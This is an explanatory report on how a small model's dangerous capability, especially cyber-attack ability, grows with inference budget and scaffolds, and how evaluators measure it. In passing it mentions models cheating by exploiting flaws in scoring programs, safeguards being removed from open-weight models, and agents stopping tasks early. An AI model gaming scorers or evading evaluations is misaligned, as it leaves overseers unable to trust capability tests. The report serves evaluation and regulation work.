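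The rate is also based on tokens instead of operations. If a model trained with ten times the compute has about three times the parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues' rule implies, each of its tokens takes about three times as much compute. A smaller model that uses 14 times as many tokens would then need only about 4.5 times as much compute per answer as the larger one. Ruiloba Portilla says the result agrees with the 2023 estimate, but that estimate was for compute, so the two agree less closely than they appear to.

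OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison because they came out on the same day. Gpt-oss-120b took an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, while gpt-oss-20b took an estimated 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP and uses 3.6 billion. Ruiloba Portilla calculated how many points each model gained when its token use grew tenfold. The larger model gained far more than the smaller one on SciCode but less on tau2-bench.

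On harder tests, the larger model generally gained more from extra tokens than the smaller one did, which suggests that the smaller model falls further behind on hard tasks as both reason for longer. This is evidence against a claim Ruiloba Portilla makes at one point, that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks.

On a plot of training compute against tokens, points with equal scores form curves shaped roughly like an L. Near the corner, a developer can exchange one kind of compute for the other. On the long-document test, for example, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to reach the same score as models trained with 10^24 to 10^25. Farther along either arm, adding more of one kind no longer makes up for having less of the other. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* likewise describes a trade-off that works only within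 a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

Ruiloba Portilla also compared models by half-year of release. On most tests, the number of tokens at which models scored best grew over time, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. Scores plateaued in every period, so there was no sign that inference alone could raise them indefinitely.

The plateau is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks. Most of the points come from different models, so scores may fall at high token counts only because some weak models write very long answers, and the best model might still improve if it reasoned for longer. Dividing the data by compute, tokens and date also leaves few points in each group. The compute figures for closed models are estimates, and the tests lean towards science and mathematics.

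Most importantly for dangerous uses, the analysis covers only single runs of each test. Ruiloba Portilla leaves for future work repeated sampling with a checker, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings. The results support keeping training compute as one measure of capability, but they don't set an upper limit on what a determined user could get from a small model.

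### Applying the rates to S

S's total under the European counting rule is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If S follows the pattern on GPQA Diamond, it needs 14 to 25 times as many tokens to match a model with ten times its training compute. The table applies the same two rates to the thresholds.

| Model to match | Training compute relative to S | Tokens needed, using 1.2 | Tokens needed, using 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
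| 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 times | 3.4 times | 4.3 times |
| 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 times | 14 times | 25 times |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 times | About 50 times | About 110 times |

If S normally uses 10,000 tokens on a hard question, the middle row means 140,000 to 250,000 tokens. At 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, the higher figure comes to about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, not counting the extra computation for long texts. One A100 chip could do that in under a minute at its rated speed, though generating text is much slower in practice. The cost wouldn't stop someone who wanted to misuse the model, and Epoch AI notes that the price of reaching a given capability is falling rapidly.

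A ceiling on the gains might stop them. The bottom row extends a rate measured over a tenfold difference in training to a 29-fold difference, and nobody has shown that the rate holds that far for a model like S. S may also have used up much of the possible gain already, since its developer trained it to reason. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such gains are not guaranteed and depend on the task and on the method of searching or checking. S could plausibly match a model above the European line on a science quiz and still fail a task that depends on facts it never learned.

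At these rates, matching a thousandfold increase in training compute, from 10^24 to 10^27, would take 3,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens. Ord's figure of 10,000 is within that range, so he and Ruiloba Portilla roughly agree on the exchange rate. They disagree about whether a model reaches its plateau long before it has used that many tokens. On present evidence, a regulator should expect a gain equivalent to about ten times the training compute on many reasoning tasks, and should treat much larger gains as possible mainly where success is easy to check.

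### Combining training and inference in one number

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney propose that regulators include inference in their measure of a model. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of logarithms, which they call straightforward but imperfect:

C_OOM = a × log(C_tr) + b × log(C_inf)

C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference compute, and a and b are weights. The proposal includes no values for the weights. With logarithms to base 10, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a to the total, and each tenfold increase in inference compute adds b. Ord's rule of thumb corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0.7. The rates from the August analysis imply b = 0.86 if the true figure is 1.2 orders of magnitude, or 0.71 if it is 1.4. Both values assume that C_inf counts tokens.

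Whoever sets the weights has to measure them in the same unit that the rule uses, because the unit changes the result. Suppose b = 0.7 and the larger model has ten times the training compute of S and about three times its parameters. If C_inf counts tokens, S needs 27 times as many tokens as the larger model to reach the same total. If C_inf counts operations, S needs 85 times as many tokens, because the larger model uses about three times as many operations per token.

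A single pair of weights would also be wrong for many tasks. More inference helps a lot when a program can check the answers and hardly at all when the model lacks a necessary fact, so each area of danger needs its own b. Even then, the sum can grow without limit as inference increases. With b = 0.7, giving S a thousand times more tokens counts the same as multiplying its training compute by 126, whether or not S can use the extra tokens. The formula also implies that curves of equal capability are straight lines on a logarithmic chart, whereas Ruiloba Portilla found L-shapes.

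Roberts and colleagues fitted a formula that handles this better. It predicts a model's loss on a task, adjusted for repeated attempts, from its parameters N, training tokens D and number of attempts k:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + G ÷ k^γ

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. As k grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, but the terms for parameters and training data stay the same. More attempts therefore can't make up for every weakness of a small or poorly trained model. The team fitted this formula to 106 models on eight tasks and found that developers who expect to make many attempts should train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, as S's developer did. S can make almost five attempts with the inference compute that a 155-billion-parameter model with the same training compute as S uses for one.

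All 106 models had fewer than a billion parameters, so their constants can't simply be carried over to S. Estimating useful weights would require the same kind of experiment at a larger scale. It would test several models from one family, trained with different amounts of compute, on the same dangerous tasks with several token budgets each. Developers have the models to do this, but outsiders mostly don't. The gpt-oss comparison covered only two models and two settings, enough to show that the weights vary but not to estimate them. The weights would also have to be updated regularly as new training methods teach models to use longer budgets.

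Someone also has to choose C_inf. In his Forethought essay, Ord objects that a threshold including inference would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself, so the same parameters could fall below the threshold for one user and above it for another. A regulator could avoid this by fixing a reference budget, such as the most that a serious misuser could afford. The budget should also allow for the size of the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a larger task takes more tokens even when the model uses no more on each part, and suggests comparing the cost with what a human would charge for the same work.

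With those choices made, a combined number could help a regulator guess before training how capable a model might become, or decide which small models to test first. It is less useful once S exists, because finding where extra tokens stop helping S requires running it on the dangerous tasks at several token budgets. Some cyber evaluations already do this, and such runs measure the capability directly.

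## Estimating what tools and surrounding software add

To repair a program or search the web, S needs software that carries out the commands it writes. Researchers call this software a scaffold or harness. Switching scaffolds may change S's scores a great deal, but it uses no training compute and doesn't change S's parameters, so the switch doesn't affect S's compute total.

### What a scaffold does

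A scaffold controls what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the task ends, according to the definition in *MedicalHarness* (2026). If S is repairing a program, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The scaffold sends S its instructions, a list of tools and the history of the task so far.
2. S writes a proposed action, such as a command that runs the program's tests.
3. The scaffold checks that it allows the action, then carries it out.
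4. It turns the result into text that S can read and adds it to the history.
5. It repeats the loop until S declares the task finished or the budget runs out.

Many scaffolds also have a memory, where the model keeps notes or files for later steps. On a long task, the history can grow longer than the model can read at once, so the scaffold summarises or drops the older parts. A poor summary can leave out a detail the model needs later.

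Some scaffolds run several instances of a model. METR, a research group that tests AI models, mostly uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe (METR, *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026). ReAct is the simple loop described above. In Triframe, one instance suggests a strategy before every action, several others propose actions, several more rate them, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action.

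### Isolating the effect

To measure what a scaffold adds, a tester runs the same model on the same tasks with the same token budget and changes only the software. *MedicalHarness* also fixes the time limit, the random seeds and the amount of text the model can read at once. Each scaffold keeps its own prompts, tool formats and stopping rules because the test compares these.

Scaffolds given the same budget can use very different amounts of it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, matched the resource limits of four scaffolds, but for the same model and benchmark one scaffold could still use more than ten times as many tokens as another. Testers should therefore record the tokens that each run consumed. Otherwise, when a scaffold merely keeps the model working for longer, they will credit the scaffold with gains that came from extra inference compute.

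The formula for R1's gains, 10^(d/b), can also convert the gain from a better scaffold into training compute. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. If ten times the training compute would have added 20 points, the extra 9.5 points are equivalent to 10^(9.5/20), or about 3 times the compute. S needs 2.9 times its total training compute to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a gain of this size would just bring it level with a model at the threshold on such tasks. But the estimate depends on the starting scaffold as much as on the new one, so a bad starting scaffold would inflate it.

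### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues sorted the improvements in their 2023 survey into tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing between answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Some of their estimates were:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
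| WebGPT: fine-tuning to use a web browser | About 13 on answering questions | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| LATS: an agent that explores branching sequences of actions | Over 10 on programming | About 80 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | 200 times |

The fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. Toolformer's gains didn't extend to translation, even though it had a translation tool.

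LATS is the survey's clearest case of a scaffold helping a smaller model outperform a larger one. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with the LATS scaffold beat GPT-4, which had taken an estimated ten times as much compute to train. However, GPT-4 had no scaffold, and LATS multiplied the running cost by 80. By Ord's rule of thumb, that much extra inference is worth a factor of about 21 in training compute, so the extra computation alone could explain the whole gain.

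More fundamentally, the compute-equivalent gain works poorly for agents. A bare model can't browse the web or run code, however much compute went into training it, so for many agent tasks no bare model can serve as the comparison. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agent scaffolds with one another instead.

### One model in several scaffolds

Researchers have since made many such comparisons. Zhang and colleagues ran four models in four scaffolds. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models on CORE-Bench, which asks them to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) published his predictions, then ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for a general assistant. The table gives each model's average score in its worst and best scaffold.

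| Model | Test | Worst | Best | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | Software repair | 30.6% | 62.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | Software repair | 31.1% | 36.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| MiniMax M3 | Planning over long texts | 12.7% | 87.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | CORE-Bench | 51.3% | 94.9% | Nadgir and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CORE-Bench | 82.1% | 100% | Nadgir and colleagues |
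| Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA, harder tasks | 56% | 84% | Starace |

Differences this large can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, DeepSeek's model beat MiniMax's at software repair, 36.1% to 30.6%, but in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, it lost, 32.2% to 62.8%. On CORE-Bench, the older GPT-5 scored 84.6% in Codex, far above GPT-5.4 in its worst scaffold, CORE-Agent. But Opus 4.6 got every task right in CORE-Agent, so neither scaffold is better for every model.

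Behavior recorded in the transcripts explains some of this. GPT-5.4 tried to read results from images of graphs in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs but 1% of its Codex runs. When a paper's code broke, repairing it worked 95% of the time, while rewriting it from scratch worked 68% of the time. Models chose repair far more often in Codex than in CORE-Agent.

Starace's 28-point gap leaves out runs that an error in Anthropic's interface cut short, and counting those as failures halves the gap. The weakest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so the comparison mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of the loop.

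METR found that changing the scaffold made no statistically significant difference to a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. It compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5, giving each model the same token budget in both scaffolds. Quadrupling the budget for Claude Code barely changed its result. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) likewise ran three models in three scaffolds on 36 AI research tasks and got the same ranking each time. The best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds. The average score varied somewhat more, which suggests that the scaffold mainly affected how reliably a model reached its best.

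These results are consistent if competent scaffolds mostly give similar scores and the large gaps come from models paired with scaffolds that don't suit them. In an extreme case, Kimi K2.7 scored about 12% on a set of multi-day office tasks in two of Zhang and colleagues' scaffolds and 70% in another. Nearly all the low-scoring runs ended normally, so a tester would have seen no crash to suggest a problem. A regulator who had used only one of the two low-scoring scaffolds would have concluded that the model couldn't do the work. But mismatches don't explain every gap, since Codex was the best scaffold for all four models on the long-text planning test, by 15 to 63 points.

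That test also shows that a good scaffold can put a small model ahead of a stronger one that lacks it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, scored 36.3% in Codex. Kimi K2.7, usually the stronger of the two, scored less than that in each of the other three scaffolds. But the stronger model usually regains its lead with the same software, and Kimi scored 54.0% in Codex. *PostTrainBench* (2026) also found a wide gap between models in a single scaffold. In Claude Code, one model scored 17.1% on a test of improving other models, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored 7.4%.

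Testing in a single scaffold probably understates what a model can do. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model solved 184 software problems across five scaffolds, but only 147 in the best single scaffold. Some of the 37 extra solutions may be due to luck, since five runs in the same scaffold would also solve more problems than one run. A fair check would compare one run in each of the five scaffolds with five runs in the best one.

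### The dispute over AISLE's test

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and released it only to selected partners. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing such flaws, responded within days. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". If he is right, a small model in software built by experts could be as dangerous as a large one, and a size threshold would miss it.

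AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the piece of code containing a FreeBSD operating system flaw, one of those Anthropic had showcased. All eight flagged it, including the smallest, gpt-oss-20b. Their results differed much more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. Only gpt-oss-120b recovered the full explanation, and Qwen3 32B, the same size as S, declared the code safe. AISLE published the transcripts, so others can check these results.

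The eight-out-of-eight result on FreeBSD is less impressive than it sounds. At a reader's suggestion, AISLE gave six of the models the repaired version of the code, three times each. They still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. A model that flags nearly all code as dangerous will catch the real flaws, but someone then has to sort out the false alarms.

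Critics' main objection is that AISLE had already done the hardest part by giving the models the right code, often with hints, whereas Mythos had to find the flaws in very large collections of files. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this objection on two of the Mythos flaws. None of the five models tested, including three leading commercial ones, found the flaw when given a whole file. They needed extremely revealing hints to succeed. Semgrep also sells security software, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models can find such flaws unaided.

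Fort concedes much of this. He calls the small models' performance an upper bound on what they would do in a fully autonomous search, and says AISLE didn't test them with tools or in a loop. He replies that a good scaffold would narrow the search to the right code before the model looked at it. That may be true, but AISLE assumed it instead of testing it. AISLE later pointed to its full system's record, which includes as many publicly credited FreeBSD flaws as Anthropic had in the same release cycle. That is better evidence for the value of the software, but it doesn't show that small models are enough, because the system has used a range of models, including Anthropic's.

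AISLE's test also did not show that small models can build working attacks, and The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that Mythos may keep an advantage there. To settle the dispute, someone would have to put small and large models in the same complete scaffold, give them the same unsearched software and budget, and count both confirmed flaws and false alarms. The test supports only the conclusion that some small models can recognise some serious flaws once something else has found the right place to look.

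### Why the gains are hard to bound

A developer can test S only with the scaffolds that exist at the time. Better ones may appear months after release and suddenly improve S, which is a reason to test again when they do. The developer may have no part in building them. *Beyond Training* distinguishes the people who build scaffolds from those who train models, and a rule that applies to training doesn't cover scaffold builders. Codex and OpenCode are open source, so anyone can adapt them for an open-weight model without telling its developer.

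There is some sign that the gains shrink as models improve, which would make them easier to estimate if the decline were predictable. In the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on software repair range from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds, while those of the later Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. This may be because a strong model can plan and correct itself without help from the software, but scores also bunch together as a benchmark gets easier.

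Starace predicted the same pattern but found it only on GAIA's easier tasks, where the gap between scaffolds fell from 25 points for the weakest Claude model to 3 for the strongest. On the harder tasks, the strongest model had the largest gap. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models and seven scaffolds, also had mixed results. Stronger models varied less between scaffolds on one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73), but not in how often they earned full marks (+0.16). A likely explanation is that scaffolds stop helping a model with tasks it finds easy but still help with tasks at the edge of its ability, which will often include dangerous ones.

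How much a small model like S would gain is even less certain. It might benefit more because it has more weaknesses to make up for, or less because it can't follow a complicated procedure. Davidson and colleagues note that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. In Starace's study, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model he tested, scored 22.6% on the easier tasks in a scaffold that made it plan everything first, 23 points below its best score.

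Training complicates the estimate further, because developers can teach a model to use a particular scaffold, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Opus 4.5 gained 20.5% when it moved from a general scaffold to Anthropic's own, while Kimi K2 Thinking lost 12.8% when it moved to OpenAI's. The comparison used only ten scenarios, but it suggests that some of a scaffold's apparent benefit comes from training. To test for this dependence, DeepSeek ran its own model in eight scaffold configurations and concluded that the model's abilities transferred well (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026).

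S's developer should therefore test it in several scaffolds, including the one it trained S to use and the best open-source ones, and treat the highest score as a lower bound. Davidson and colleagues recommend adding a safety buffer, so that precautions begin before a model becomes dangerous. They cite the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. The right size for the buffer is still a guess, since nobody has measured how much next year's best scaffold will add to a model released today.

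## Measuring dangerous capability at several budgets

Counting S's compute and converting its other gains into compute gives a wide range of estimates. Reinforcement learning, a stronger teacher, longer reasoning and a good scaffold could each be worth several times more compute on some tasks and nothing on others. Multiplying these factors would count some gains twice, since the gains from reasoning training and longer reasoning partly depend on each other. Testing S on dangerous tasks avoids this problem by measuring the combined effect.

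The result of a capability test depends on how many tokens the model may use on each attempt. The best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) recommends replacing the single score with a capability curve, which plots a model's score against its token budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

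### Choosing the tasks

A useful test starts from a specific harm. Suppose a regulator worries that a criminal with little technical skill could use S to break into a company's network and steal data. The regulator can list what such an attack requires, find tasks with the same requirements, and decide in advance what score would be worrying.

AISI's narrow cyber suite consists of "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. A program can score these instantly, but each one covers only a fragment of a real attack. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, uses complete scenarios because models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or fix their own mistakes.

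AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a whole attack. The best known, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. The model starts with access to a small company's network and has to steal passwords, move between machines and take data from a protected database. AISI records how many steps a model completes, so it can distinguish a model that gets a third of the way from one that gets nowhere.

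Nobody defends the network in The Last Ones, so completing it doesn't show that a model could beat a company with a competent security team. For this reason, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends test environments with active defenders. Biological harm is even harder to test this way, because no program can score a laboratory protocol the way it can score a captured flag. Most of what follows is therefore about cyber attacks and may not carry over to other dangers.

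### Bringing out the model's best performance

A tester first needs to find a set-up in which the model works well. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization does this on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the real test on separate tasks, because a tester who used the same tasks for both might tune the set-up to the test.

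Several ordinary choices can make a model look weaker than it is:

- **Safeguards left on.** A refusal looks like a failure. For the range described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. This matters especially for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards themselves.
- **An early version of the model.** AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had managed this before, including the earlier version of Mythos.
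- **Too little memory.** Unless the scaffold summarises the older history, a long run may end well before the budget does.
- **A single submission.** A model that could have corrected its answer never gets the chance.
- **Stopping early.** PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve another model, yet several stopped after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher, as joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, points out.

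In AISI's technical paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. Allowing repeated submissions raised the models' scores by between 6 and 17 points, depending on the benchmark.

Resubmitting answers can help more when the tester tells the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A tester should give this feedback only where a misuser would get it too, as hackers usually do.

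### Sweeping the budget

The tester doesn't need a separate set of runs for each budget. One set of long runs gives the whole curve:

1. Choose the largest affordable budget and tell the model what it is.
2. Run every task several times. AISI generally uses five runs and METR six.
3. Record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded.
4. Check the successful runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.
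5. For each smaller budget t, calculate: score(t) = runs that succeeded within t tokens ÷ all runs.
6. Plot the scores on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of the budget takes up the same width.

METR used the same method to check whether it had given Claude Opus 4.5 enough tokens. METR (2026) discusses a weakness of this method. A model given a budget of 50 million tokens may work differently from one given 2 million, so the curve may understate performance at small budgets. A few separate runs with a small budget would show whether this matters.

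To judge whether the curve is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log10(2)

The result is in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as weak remaining growth. The cut-off is arbitrary, but stating one in advance stops a developer from deciding afterwards that a rising curve looks flat enough.

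To guard against lucky successes, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as unlocked only if a model solves it in at least two of five runs. Some tasks give the same result every time and others vary, so AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that keeps repeating a task while its result is uncertain and stops once it is stable.

Testers must also say how they count tokens. An agent rereads its history at every step, and that rereading makes up much of the total on a long task. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counts it, but another tester could reasonably leave it out. The paper argues that for long runs the choice moves the curve sideways without changing its shape. But 10 million tokens in one test may still be a much smaller budget than 10 million in another.

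Many published scores come without a stated budget. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues found reporting results on the benchmarks in their own study, including developers' model documentation, 42 gave no token limit. A regulator who receives a score for S should ask for the token limit before drawing any conclusion from the score.

### What AISI found

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, describes tests that AISI and Irregular ran with large budgets. Each organization used some of its own private cyber tasks to test models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, and newer models gained more than older ones. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks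 only when the budget increased from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have suggested that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

These long runs cost AISI only about $10 on average, and the most expensive was less than $60. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and that it can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold.

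AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. The person running the model needed no particular skill to get this improvement.

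Using a better model raised scores more than using a larger token budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. That is nearly six times as many steps, whereas using ten times the tokens increased the number by at most 59%. On the industrial range, even the latest models averaged fewer than 1.5 of the seven steps.

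The July study measured how the token budget changes a model's time horizon on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. AISI defines the horizon as the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. If the trend were 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months. The two estimates cover different periods, so this is only an illustration, but a forecast of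 when a dangerous model will arrive could be badly wrong just because it relies on an old budget.

The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 2-hour one. In May, the longest task in the suite took a human 12 hours, so the estimate probably extends the fitted curve beyond any task AISI had tested. Only six tasks took eight hours or more. The human times are also uncertain. For The Last Ones, AISI gives about 14 hours in its paper on the ranges and about 20 hours in the July study.

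Long tasks need large budgets partly because there is more work to do. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in any successful run of each task with the time a skilled human would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and AISI estimates that week-long work would take billions. Token use grew in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. Increasing the budget 20 times made the horizon only about seven times longer. It should have become at least 20 times longer if tokens had been the only constraint, so the models' own limits mattered too.

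Results vary much more outside cyber attacks. The table uses the average gains that McFadyen and colleagues report from exceeding each benchmark's usual budget. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
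| TerminalBench (work in a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Raw gains were small on both software tests, but the budget for TerminalBench grew by only about a third. For that increase, its scores rose almost as steeply as those in mathematics, so it would be wrong to conclude from the small raw gain that the usual budget had been enough. The averages also hide wide differences between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks.

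### A line that a small budget misses

AISI illustrates the danger of testing with small budgets with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose S has these success rates on a set of network attacks, and the regulator has decided that a 20% success rate is dangerous.

Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is a 25-fold increase, or log2(25) = 4.64 doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount, it adds 25 ÷ 4.64, or about 5.4 points. S has to gain 15 points to reach the line, which takes 2.8 doublings:

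2 million × 2^2.8 ≈ 14 million tokens

A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would cover only 2.3 doublings and give a score of 17.5%. The tester would report that S was below the line, even though anyone using 14 million tokens could take it across. By the rule of two operations per parameter per token, even a 50-million-token attempt would take about a millionth of the compute used to train S. Counting training compute would not distinguish the model that succeeds 5% of the time from the one that succeeds 30%.

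At 10 million tokens, the curve's slope is about 18 points per tenfold increase in tokens, far above the cut-off of 1, so the result should have been reported as "at least 17.5%, and rising". A careful tester could have predicted the crossing by extending the line by half a doubling of the token budget.

Chance could also hide the fact that a model has crossed the line. With five runs of each of 71 tasks, or 355 runs in total, the standard error of a 17.5% success rate is at least √(0.175 × 0.825 ÷ 355), or about 2 percentage points. It is larger in practice because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A score of 17.5% is therefore hard to tell apart from 20% even at the right budget, which is a good reason to act somewhat before a model reaches the line. The developer's safety framework determines what it must do then.

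### Cost per success and the minimum informative budget

Whether a budget of 14 million tokens is realistic depends on what it costs. Irregular proposes measuring this with the cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

It equals the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. METR describes this ratio as the expected cost of a correct answer for someone who keeps trying, if attempts are independent. The person must also be able to tell when an attempt has worked.

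The table applies this to S's imaginary curve, assuming that tokens cost $0.20 per million and that every run uses its whole budget. That price is in line with AISI's average of $10 for a run with a 50-million-token limit.

| Token budget | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 1.0% | $0.24 | $23 |
| 3 million | 8.1% | $0.60 | $7 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $2.00 | $11 |
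| 14 million | 20.1% | $2.80 | $14 |
| 50 million | 30.0% | $10.00 | $33 |

As runs get longer, the cost per success falls at first, because very short runs almost never succeed, and then rises as more of the money goes on attempts that would fail anyway. AISI and Irregular found this dip in their data on difficult tasks. AISI suggests that finding the low point can help testers choose a budget without overspending.

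That advice is risky for safety tests. In this example the dip comes at about 3 million tokens, where S succeeds 8% of the time and looks safe. The dip shows how a thrifty attacker would spend money, but the regulator also needs to know what a determined one could achieve, and even the most expensive success here costs only $33. Averaging across tasks also hides the hardest ones. If an attack takes at least 10 million tokens, no number of 3-million-token attempts will solve it. Cost per success is more useful when the tester calculates it separately for each task.

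To find out how much testing is enough, AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets". The aim is to raise the budget until the model solves no new tasks. A tester could keep doubling the budget until a doubling adds no new solved tasks and the slope falls below the chosen cut-off. S's imaginary curve hasn't reached that point at 50 million tokens, so the tester would have to continue, or report the score as a lower bound and state the budget.

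The minimum budget has to be measured again for each new model, since newer models tend to keep improving at larger budgets. All ten models that AISI ran on its capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, by McFadyen and colleagues' cut-off. AISI has since reported higher scores for the latest models at budgets above 100 million. As tokens get cheaper, criminals will also be able to afford budgets that only a government could afford today.

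Full tests on this scale take many tokens, so it would help to predict their results from short runs. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) studied an evaluation with 107 tasks, each run five times with up to 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion tokens in all. Twenty runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next.

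This could help a regulator decide which of many small models to test fully. It can't replace the full test, because Jorgensen and colleagues found that new models become able to solve new tasks that are hard to predict. They also found that the number of tokens a model needs to solve a given task varies fairly little from run to run. So if S needs about 20 million tokens for an attack, a hundred attempts of 1 million each will probably all fail.

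### Reading a flat curve

A flat curve is good evidence about a model only if the tester knows why it is flat. On HealthBench, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. The models may also have lacked the medical knowledge, or the scoring program may not have given better answers higher scores.

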